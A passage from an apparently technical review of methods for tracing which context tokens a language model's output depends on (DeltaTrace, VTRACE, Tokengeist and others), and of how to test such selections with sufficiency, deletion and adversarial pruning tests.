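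To divide the change, DeltaTrace works backward through the network and replaces each gradient with the average slope between the two runs. For the function h = a², increasing a from 1 to 3 raises h by 8. Using the gradient at 3, which is 6, would give a rise of 6 × 2 = 12. The average slope is 8/2 = 4, which gives the correct rise of 4 × 2 = 8. When two quantities that are multiplied together both change, the method splits their joint effect equally. If an attention weight goes from 0.2 to 0.6 and the value it multiplies goes from 1 to 3, their product rises by 1.6, and the method assigns 0.8 to each.

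The whole procedure takes two forward runs and one backward pass. On 16 examples, it took 11.40 seconds and used 18.76 GB of memory, while FlashTrace with one hop took 12.16 seconds and used 21.49 GB.

Liang and colleagues compared the methods on 1,243 examples that the FlashTrace researchers released. The table shows some of their results for Qwen3-8B, where FlashTrace used three hops and information flow routes used none. The figures are the percentage of the annotated evidence that each method found within a fixed token budget. For HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, they are the percentage of questions for which the method found every supporting fact.

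| Task | Information flow routes | FlashTrace | DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieving 2 keys | 47.1 | 46.3 | 67.2 |
| Retrieving 8 keys | 1.2 | 7.7 | 13.6 |
| Retrieving 8 values of one key | 17.9 | 19.5 | 25.2 |
| Following a chain of variable assignments | 79.4 | 76.6 | 87.8 |
| HotpotQA | 85.4 | 75.0 | 85.4 |

DeltaTrace found more evidence than FlashTrace on all 11 tasks with annotations. It also had the smallest area in the deletion test on 10 of 13 tasks. On Qwen3.5-9B, a model that partly replaces attention with a running memory, it beat FlashTrace on 9 of 13. Unlike the evidence counts, the deletion test may favour DeltaTrace, because it replaces tokens with the same marker as DeltaTrace and runs between the same two prompts.

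These results also weaken the case for FlashTrace's hops. Information flow routes, the method from which FlashTrace takes its scores, uses no hops, yet it found more evidence than FlashTrace on 6 of the 11 tasks. FlashTrace did better in the deletion test on 12 of 13 tasks, but usually by a small margin. The figures come from a competing paper, so an independent comparison would help.

DeltaTrace doesn't follow influence through the choice of words, because the response is identical in both runs. Removing a prompt token can change how the model represents the word "Martha" in its reasoning, but not whether the word appears there. The method usually explains the reasoning and the answer together, so a prompt token that made the model write "Martha" gets credit for that directly, whether or not the answer depended on the name.

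For a long response, most of the score therefore explains the reasoning. If the model writes 1,000 tokens on a wrong idea and then abandons it, the words that suggested the idea may score highly even though they had no effect on the answer. CAGE would give those words low scores as long as the answer's edges to the abandoned passage were weak.

In the variable-assignment tasks, though, Liang and colleagues explained only the answer tokens, and DeltaTrace still recovered 87.8% of the chain. An accurate measurement with the response held fixed can thus find much of what FlashTrace recovers only with extra hops. The comparison doesn't show whether also counting paths would help, because DeltaTrace and FlashTrace differ in too many other ways.

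### A few hops or all paths

*Tracing the Evidence* makes the strongest case for counting every path. Its method, VTRACE, treats image patches as tokens alongside the text tokens. In one example, the evidence for the answer was a police officer's cap, which influenced words such as "wearing" and "badge" in the model's reasoning. The cap ranked 164th of the 176 image patches by direct influence, 51st by its strongest path alone, and 2nd by the sum of all its paths. No single path was very strong, as in the second example above.

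VTRACE sums the paths with nearly the same formula as CAGE, but it divides every weight by the largest weight in the matrix, so the weights arriving at a token don't have to sum to 1. This preserves the difference between tokens that depend strongly on earlier text and tokens that hardly depend on it.

It also means totals can grow with the number of paths. Suppose 1,000 tokens lie between a source and the answer, and every edge among them has 1% of the strongest edge's weight. The direct edge contributes 0.01, but all the paths together add up to 0.01 × 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 210. Large totals are harmless in themselves because only the ranking matters for selection, but a token could rank highly because many weak paths start from it. VTRACE has a setting that makes longer paths count for less, but it is off by default.

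On six sets of visual questions, with image and text tokens ranked together, VTRACE reduced the area in the deletion test by an average of 18.0% compared with the best of seven other methods, usually FlashTrace. Counting indirect paths contributed most to VTRACE's performance. Without it, the area rose from 0.187 to 0.273, whereas leaving out either of the other two components raised it only to 0.200. This test compared counting all paths with counting no indirect paths, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement a few hops would have recovered.

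The calculation also takes little compute. VTRACE took 0.24 seconds to explain one part of the output and 0.26 seconds to explain every token of it, since both use the same matrix. At about 3,000 tokens it used 31 GB of memory, while AttnLRP used 87 GB. But the matrix has an entry for every pair of tokens, so its size grows with the square of the text's length. FlashTrace avoids this by never building such a matrix. The tests covered three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, all of which work with images. Nobody has shown that the advantage is as large for long texts without images.

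*How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) counts indirect influence another way. Its method, FlowTracer, treats attention weights as the capacities of pipes and lets each token pass on only as much as it receives, so the totals don't grow. FlowTracer is meant to find the reasoning tokens that deserve the most weight in training, and it did less well as an explanation method in VTRACE's tests. On one set of mathematical questions, the area (lower is better) was 0.274 for FlowTracer, 0.241 for FlashTrace and 0.178 for VTRACE.

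### Tracing a conversation back turn by turn

In a conversation with an assistant that uses software tools, the source of a statement can be many turns back. In an example from Tang and colleagues, an airline's assistant tells a customer that "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". This statement rests on an earlier turn, where the assistant concluded that the customer was eligible. It based that conclusion on the customer's health reason and an insurance record, which it had looked up with an ID the customer gave near the beginning. Applied once to the whole conversation, an attribution method gave its highest score to a message that confirmed the cancellation and didn't mention insurance.

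The Tokengeist system applies the attribution method again to each turn it finds, stopping at turns written by the user or the operator. From a tool's result, it goes automatically to the assistant turn that called the tool, then looks for the source of the details in that call. By default, it follows up to three turns from each turn, for up to eight steps. The number of attribution calls could in principle grow like 3⁸, or 6,561, but Tokengeist explains each turn only once, so a conversation of 27 turns needs at most about 27 calls.

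The researchers tested it on 3,970 statements from 685 conversations and measured source recall, the share of the original sources that a method found. Across four models, they report recall of 11–38% for a single application and 82–94% with recursion. Some of their results fall outside these ranges. With AttnTrace's scores and the model Qwen2.5-7B, for example, a single application found 55.2% of the sources in one of the two sets of conversations, and recursion found 71.4% in the other.

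Part of this gap comes from how the test works. A single application returns at most three turns, while recursion can return many more and so has more chances to include a source. Edge F1 is a better measure because it penalizes wrong edges, and recursion improved it too. With averaged attention and Qwen2.5-7B, edge F1 rose from 39.5% to 73.0% in one set of conversations and from 20.6% to 55.0% in the other. But a single application can't produce edges between earlier turns, so it could never have scored well on long chains. It already did well when the source was only one step away.

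The automatic step from a tool's result to the call accounts for a third to a half of the improvement in edge F1, but almost none of the improvement in source recall. In one set of conversations, it added at most 4 percentage points, while recursion added between 33 and 71.

Tokengeist follows every edge that passes its relative threshold and ignores the rest. It never multiplies or adds weights along a path, so it doesn't calculate total influence. If the tokens in the second example were turns, the cut-off would be 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.17, and all ten edges of 0.08 would fail it. Tokengeist would return p2 and miss p1, just as an ordinary threshold does. Recursion helps with long chains of strong edges, but not with influence divided among many weak ones.

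One reason to doubt that the benchmark measures what the models used is that language models wrote the reference graphs. GPT-5.4 chose the statements, four models traced the sources, and a majority vote settled most of the final versions. Three of the researchers reviewed the graphs for 100 statements, and people decided the 1.1% of cases in which no two models agreed closely enough. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their scores measure agreement with these annotations, not with the model's internal workings.

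An annotator can see where information first appeared, but not where the model read it. If a customer gives an ID in turn 3 and a tool repeats it in turn 9, a reference graph may list turn 3 as the source even if the model copied the ID from turn 9. In one of the two sets of conversations, GPT-4.1 wrote the assistant's turns, and the researchers explained them using the attention of smaller models such as Llama-3.1-8B. The smaller models' attention can show where the information was, but it is at best indirect evidence of what GPT-4.1 relied on. The researchers therefore had two of the smaller models rewrite the assistant's turns, then explained each model's text using its own attention. Recursion still helped, raising edge F1 from 32.1% to 58.7% for Llama, but they could use only the 398 statements whose full chain of sources was still intact after the rewriting.

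The second reason is that recursion also helps a method that doesn't look at a model at all. When turns were scored only by how similar their text was in meaning, recursion raised source recall from 58.5% to 80.7% in one set of conversations and from 39.8% to 76.5% in the other. Similarity in meaning can't show that a model used a passage, so much of the improvement must come from following the information back through the conversation. The similarity method was much worse than attention at finding the correct intermediate turns, with an edge F1 of 37.4% in the first set compared with about 73% for attention. Attention therefore adds something that similarity lacks, but the benchmark can't show whether attention reveals the path the model took or is just a better way to guess where the information came from.

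That may be enough for someone checking the refund claim, since the customer's message and the insurance record are the right places to look either way. Someone trying to find out why the assistant made a false claim needs to know what the model used, so the deletion test results of CAGE, DeltaTrace and VTRACE are more relevant than Tokengeist's recall.

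## How to test whether the selected part is faithful

CAGE, DeltaTrace and VTRACE all did well in the deletion test, but an output can depend on a few tokens that aren't enough to produce it on their own. A reader who sees only part of a graph therefore needs the results of two tests, one that removes that part and one that keeps only that part.

Let x be the full context, y the original output and S the part shown to the reader. If x_S is the text with only S kept, and x∖S is the text with S removed, the tests measure

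sufficiency loss = P(y | x) − P(y | x_S)

deletion drop = P(y | x) − P(y | x∖S).

A good selection has a sufficiency loss near zero and a large deletion drop, which DeYoung and colleagues call "comprehensiveness". A sufficiency loss far below zero is also a warning, because it means the output is more likely given the selection than given the full text. The selection probably leaves out something that made the output less likely.

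### Duplicated facts and joint facts

Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 when the context contains the necessary information and 0.1 when it doesn't. Only two sentences in the context matter, A and B. They either state the same fact or state two different facts that are both needed for the answer.

| Sentences shown | What A and B state | Sufficiency loss | Deletion drop |
|---|---|---|---|
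| A | the same fact | 0 | 0 |
| A | two facts needed together | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| A and B | the same fact | 0 | 0.8 |
| A and B | two facts needed together | 0 | 0.8 |

If sentences A and B state the same fact, A passes the sufficiency test but fails the deletion test, because the model can still use the fact in B. If they state different facts and the answer needs both, A passes only the deletion test.

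Showing both sentences passes both tests whether or not one sentence would have been enough. Distinguishing these cases takes two more runs, one with only A and one with only B.

The tests also give conflicting results on real data. For example, the phrase pairs of Ray Choudhury and colleagues did well on sufficiency but badly in the deletion test.

### Several correct explanations

When sentences A and B state the same fact, each is a smallest sufficient context, so a search that returns only A is correct. The number of equally good answers grows quickly with the number of repeated facts. If an output needs three facts and the text states each of them twice, there are 2³ = 8 smallest sufficient sets of three sentences, and no sentence is in all of them.

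A reader who sees only A is likely to conclude that B played no part and that changing A would change the answer. Both conclusions can be wrong. For example, if someone deletes A to stop a model from revealing a customer's address, the model can still read the address in B.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls it "overdetermination" when several causes are each enough to produce the same behaviour. It argues that researchers should then report all the equally good explanations instead of picking one arbitrarily. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't always help, because the alternatives can be equally simple. The paper's main remedy is to use more kinds of intervention, such as deleting one of two causes, then the other, then both.

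Listing every sufficient set is impossible for a long text, but a program can delete the set it found and search again. If the model still produces the output from the remaining text, that text contains a completely separate explanation. For example, if the output depends on three facts and the text states each one twice, two searches find all six sentences. If the text states one of the facts only once, the model can't produce the output after the whole set is deleted, and the second search misses the alternative sentences for the other two facts. The program should therefore also try deleting the sentences one at a time.

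There is good evidence that neural networks contain such alternatives. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined networks small enough to test every candidate explanation and found that several different circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour without error.

Oskin (*Through the Looking Glass*, 2026) found something similar in a language model with the architecture of GPT-2 small. The model has 46,080 components, each a single feed-forward unit or a single channel of an attention head. For each prediction, Oskin searched for a small set of components that still produced the same token when all the others at that position were set to zero. Starting the search from different components often led to a different set. About half the pairs of sets shared at least half their components, but a fifth had none in common.

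Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested groups of neurons on questions with a hidden intermediate step. The answer to one question about *The Lion King* is "Scar", but the model must first identify the main character, Simba. Yavuz chose 12 neurons, gave them the values they had when the model was asked only for the main character, and checked whether the model now preferred "Simba". Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test every subset.

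Across three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, changing all 12 neurons switched the preferred answer in 28 of 32 cases. In 17 of the 28, changing either of two non-overlapping subsets was enough to switch it. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less sure of its answer, but in only 4 of the other 13. Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results, so the link with confidence needs another test. If the link also holds for tokens, searching for alternatives is most worthwhile when the model was less sure of its original output.

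### What replaces the removed text

Deleting "27" from the football report shouldn't change the answer "21 yards", because 21 is still the shortest distance. Replacing "27" with "19" should change it, because 19 is now the shortest. Deletion tests whether the answer depends on the number being there, while replacement tests whether a different number would change the answer. A finding that "27" had no effect is incomplete unless the researcher states which test they used.

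Replacing tokens with a mask symbol, an end-of-sequence marker or a vector of zeros can bring back the problem that compatibility training addresses.

The choice of replacement values can reverse a conclusion. In another experiment, Yavuz asked Qwen3-0.6B questions about capital cities, each with two options, and set 12 selected neurons to zero. The model's preference for the right answer fell by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The selected neurons also mattered for rephrased and new questions. But when Yavuz replaced their values with those from other capital questions, the answers didn't change. The values were nearly the same for every question, so there was no sign that these neurons carried information about any particular city.

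An instruction to answer with A or B may rank high because deleting it ruins the output, even though it doesn't explain why the model chose A. One way to detect such tokens is to replace each token with the one in the same position in a similar prompt. The instruction would be the same in both prompts, so replacing it would have no effect.

Sufficiency tests are especially sensitive to the choice of replacement value. Oskin ran both tests on the components that contributed most to each prediction, using three kinds of value.

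| Replacement | Removing the components changed the prediction | Keeping only the components preserved it |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 81% | 33% |
| Average value | 74% | 5% |
| Value from another input | 75% | 3% |

Oskin explains that much of what the other components contribute counts against the predicted token, and setting them to zero removes those contributions. Token graphs are likely to have the same imbalance between the tests. If a picture shows three sentences out of 600, the deletion test changes those three, while the sufficiency test changes the other 597.

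Researchers studying circuits found this problem earlier. According to *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026), Miller and colleagues found in 2024 that faithfulness scores for circuits were highly sensitive to seemingly minor details of how researchers removed components. The scores therefore partly measured the researchers' choices.

Mahale tested how much such choices change the circuit itself by combining published settings for finding a circuit in GPT-2 small, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. Half of all pairs of circuits shared at most 4% of their edges. About 48% of the circuits placed the behaviour mainly in the model's early layers and 44% mainly in its late layers, so they gave contradictory explanations of the same task. Most of the variation in circuit size came from the replacement method combined with the source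 of the replacement values.

Some of the disagreement arose because the circuits differed in size. Among circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs still disagreed about the main layers, compared with 38% for random circuits, so the circuits did contain some information. The study covers only one model and one task. Token graphs may be more stable, but a researcher can't assume this without trying more than one replacement.

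### How much text is kept

Almost any selection passes both tests if it is large enough. If a method keeps 590 of 600 sentences, the model will probably give the same answer from those sentences alone and fail to give it when they are removed. Comparisons between methods are therefore fair only when the selections are the same size.

For ranked lists, it's enough to cut every list at the same length. The problem is harder to spot in two measures that Zhao and Shan proposed in 2024, which use each token's score, from 0 to 1, instead of a ranking. The sufficiency test keeps each token with a probability equal to its score and otherwise sets its vector to zero. The deletion test keeps each token with a probability of one minus its score, so a token with a score of 0.9 has a 10% chance of staying.

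Let H be the distance between the model's next-token probabilities for the full text and for the altered text. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no overlap. If H₀ is the distance when every vector is zero, the measures are

soft sufficiency = max(0, H₀ − H_kept) / H₀

soft comprehensiveness = H_removed / H₀,

where H_kept comes from the sufficiency test and H_removed from the deletion test. Higher is better for both.

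Huang and Chan (2026) point out in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that a method with higher scores keeps more text. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, while gradient-based methods kept about 20. The random scores achieved a soft sufficiency of 0.132, better than every established method in the comparison.

Their correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals a target π. Suppose four words have scores of 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. The program keeps 1.6 of them on average. Squaring the scores gives 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01, which add up to 1, so the program now keeps one word on average and π is 0.25. The words' ranking by score stays the same. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and measure the area under the resulting curve.

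Huang and Chan also introduce Grad-ELLM, an attribution method that combines attention with gradients. When the amount of text was controlled, Grad-ELLM had the best average soft comprehensiveness on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. No method was consistently best on soft sufficiency, and only gradient × input ranked in the top three for both models. Huang and Chan conclude that Grad-ELLM covers more of the text that supports an output, while gradient × input identifies the most important words more precisely. In a negative film review, Grad-ELLM highlighted the phrase "very little positive", while other methods tended to highlight single words such as "positive".

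The evidence for Grad-ELLM's lead is weak. On one model it led by 0.520 to 0.517. On the other it led by 0.919 to 0.887, but that lead came entirely from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Several methods, including plain attention, had better averages on the other four datasets. On each model, random scores also beat at least two real methods on soft comprehensiveness.

The methods outperformed random scores only when π was above about 0.5, which is a more serious problem for anyone choosing a small part of a graph. For a prompt of 12,374 tokens, that means keeping more than 6,000. The measures therefore provide no evidence that the few dozen tokens in a readable picture are the right ones. However, the result doesn't prove that the top-ranked tokens are wrong, because setting most of the vectors to zero may leave too little intelligible text for any method to do well.

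### What adversarial pruning keeps

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) show how a small graph can pass a sufficiency test and still leave out most of the computation. They trained a 67-million-parameter language model and split its weight matrices into simple parts, about 10,000 of which the model used. For a given prompt, they looked for the fewest parts that still predicted the next word, such as "her" after "The princess lost".

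The full model gave the word "her" a probability of 0.586. The graph was pruned in two ways. One switched off everything outside the graph and checked whether "her" was still likely. The other, adversarial sampling, used an optimizer to choose which of the omitted parts to leave on, fully or partly, to damage the prediction most. The graph had to keep "her" likely under these combinations too.

| Pruning | Parts in the graph | Probability of "her", all omitted parts off | Probability of "her", damaging combination |
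|---|---|---|---|
| Without adversarial sampling | 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |
| With adversarial sampling | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The six-part graph is easy to read. One of its two paths carries the information that a princess is female, and the other detects the verb "lost", which makes a pronoun likely. These almost exactly match the two strongest paths in the larger graph, so the small graph is useful.

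But the small graph leaves out the parts that suppress other words. The six parts can produce "her" when everything else is off, but in the real model the rest is running too. One sign of the omission is that the six parts give "her" a probability of 0.895, well above the original 0.586. The 150-part graph also exceeds the original probability, and Bushnaq and colleagues say it's still incomplete.

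They found the same pattern in a prompt where the model must close an angle bracket. Adversarial pruning kept 158 parts, while ordinary pruning kept 14. Switching off certain attention parts in the full model lowered the probability of the closing bracket from 0.547 to 0.015. When they switched off the same parts in the larger graph, with everything outside that graph already off, the probability stayed at about 1. A test in such a stripped-down model can therefore make an essential part look unnecessary.

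The same problem can occur in text. In the review that calls a film "gripping but badly acted", if the effects of "gripping" and "badly" cancel out, deleting both words changes nothing. A search that deletes all the omitted words together can therefore leave both out of the explanation. But if the model prefers "positive" by a margin of 1 and "gripping" adds 2 to that margin, removing only "gripping" lowers it to −1 and changes the answer.

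For a token graph, the stricter test keeps the selection S and adds back some of the omitted text, R:

worst-case loss = max over R of [P(y | x) − P(y | x_S∪R)].

The ordinary sufficiency test tries only the case where R, the set of unselected sentences kept in the text, is empty. With 590 unselected sentences, R has 2⁵⁹⁰ possible values, too many to test. A program could instead remove each unselected sentence in turn, which takes 590 runs, or try 100 random combinations. The worst loss it finds is a lower bound on the worst loss over all values of R.

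A selection doesn't have to remain faithful under every combination of removals. Bushnaq and colleagues note that an optimizer can exploit random interference from parts that hardly matter, and they don't know how much robustness to require. Their division of the model held up reasonably well after 20 steps of adversarial optimization but failed badly after 160. They suggest considering which removals people would make in practice. For a document, these are probably whole sentences and paragraphs, not arbitrary combinations of words.

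### Following edges or taking the top of the ranking

Oskin tested whether following a graph's edges gives a better selection than ranking alone. For a typical prediction, 53 components supplied 90% of the net contribution to the token's logit. For each feed-forward unit in this set, Oskin added the components that supplied 90% of its input, then repeated this step until there were none left to add. The resulting graph contained about 700 components, or 1.6% of the model.

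Oskin then kept only this graph and checked whether the model still predicted the same token. As a comparison, Oskin kept an equal number of components chosen by their direct contribution to the output.

| Model | Predictions tested | Preserved by following edges | Preserved by the top-ranked components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oskin's GPT-2-sized model | 28 | 54% | 32% |
| Oskin's GPT-2-sized model | 150 | 60% | 65% |
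| The same design with another activation function | 150 | 63% | 78% |
| GPT-2 | 150 | 65% | 87% |

With 28 predictions, following edges looked much better, but the larger sample reversed the result. The margin of error for each percentage was about 19 points in the small sample and 8 in the large one. The five-point difference on Oskin's main model could therefore be due to chance, but the 22-point difference on GPT-2 probably isn't.

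According to Oskin, a prediction survives if the components pushing directly towards it are kept, whereas following edges uses much of the budget on the components behind them. But picking the top-ranked components isn't enough when the set is very small. Oskin's search found sufficient sets with a median size of eight components, while the eight top-ranked components preserved only 7% of the same predictions.

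The graph did better in the deletion test, where removing 56 of its components changed the prediction 95% of the time. A heavily pruned graph can thus contain components the output depends on without containing enough to produce that output.

These results don't settle whether a token graph should follow influence through earlier output. Oskin followed edges only within one token position and stopped at attention, so the graph has no paths between tokens.

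Oskin's explanation suggests that the answer depends on what the test keeps. In the question about Kam Heskin, the model writes "Martha" in its reasoning and then counts letters. If the test keeps that reasoning, the model can still get the same count without the sentence that names Martha Coolidge as the director. If the model must rewrite its reasoning from the selected text, it needs that sentence. Testing with fixed reasoning favours direct sources, while testing with new reasoning favours sources in the prompt, so researchers should report which test they used.

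The comparison is easy to repeat. Anyone who proposes a more elaborate way to select tokens can compare it with simply taking the same number of top-ranked tokens, on well over 28 examples.

### What to report beside the picture

The **weight omitted** means little unless the report says how it treats negative weights. If three edges have weights of 6, 3 and −5, the strongest edge alone covers 150% of the net weight, 67% of the positive weight or 43% of the absolute weight. In Oskin's model, reaching 90% of a prediction took 53 components by net contribution and 23,971 by absolute contribution. Oskin prefers the net figure because the opposing contributions are spread thinly and don't form a rival explanation. But the absolute figure is safer for a reader who wants to know how much the picture leaves out, because opposing weights can't cancel out.

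The omitted weight can't replace the tests. When Oskin removed components, the token's logit fell by only about half the sum of their contributions, because the remaining components made up for some of the loss.

The report should include the probabilities from each test, what replaced the removed text, and the results for an empty selection and for random selections of the same size. In Oskin's experiment, the model produced the same token for 12% of the predictions even with every component at that position set to zero, so no set of components deserved credit for those predictions. If removing the selection leaves the output unchanged, the report should note that another part of the text is also sufficient and show that part if possible.

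*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a brain-scanning study in which a dead fish appeared to respond to photographs of people. It recommends a similar control for neural networks, running the whole procedure on a network with random weights. If the resulting graph looks as convincing as the trained model's, we can learn little about the trained model from its graph.

**Stability under another threshold.** Lowering the threshold on a fixed ranking can only add edges, so the number of edges two pictures share mostly reflects their sizes. A more useful test is whether the reader would reach the same conclusion from both, for example about the main source of an answer. This test can use a rule proposed by Mahale, in which a researcher tries many reasonable settings and accepts a conclusion only if at least 80% to 95% of them agree. In Mahale's study, 41% of the settings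 supported the most common conclusion.

For the answer "21 yards", an invented report might look like this:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Sentences shown | 2 of 40 |
| Absolute weight omitted | 35% |
| Probability of the answer, full text | 0.90 |
| Only the two sentences | 0.86 |
| Two sentences deleted | 0.15 |
| All 40 sentences deleted | 0.05 |
| Two random sentences only, average of 20 draws | 0.06 |
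| Main source with the threshold halved or doubled | unchanged |

The sufficiency loss is 0.04 and the deletion drop is 0.75, so the selection passes both tests. Computing the probabilities takes 24 runs of the model. If the probability with the two sentences deleted had been 0.88 instead of 0.15, the picture would need a note that the same distances appear elsewhere in the report.
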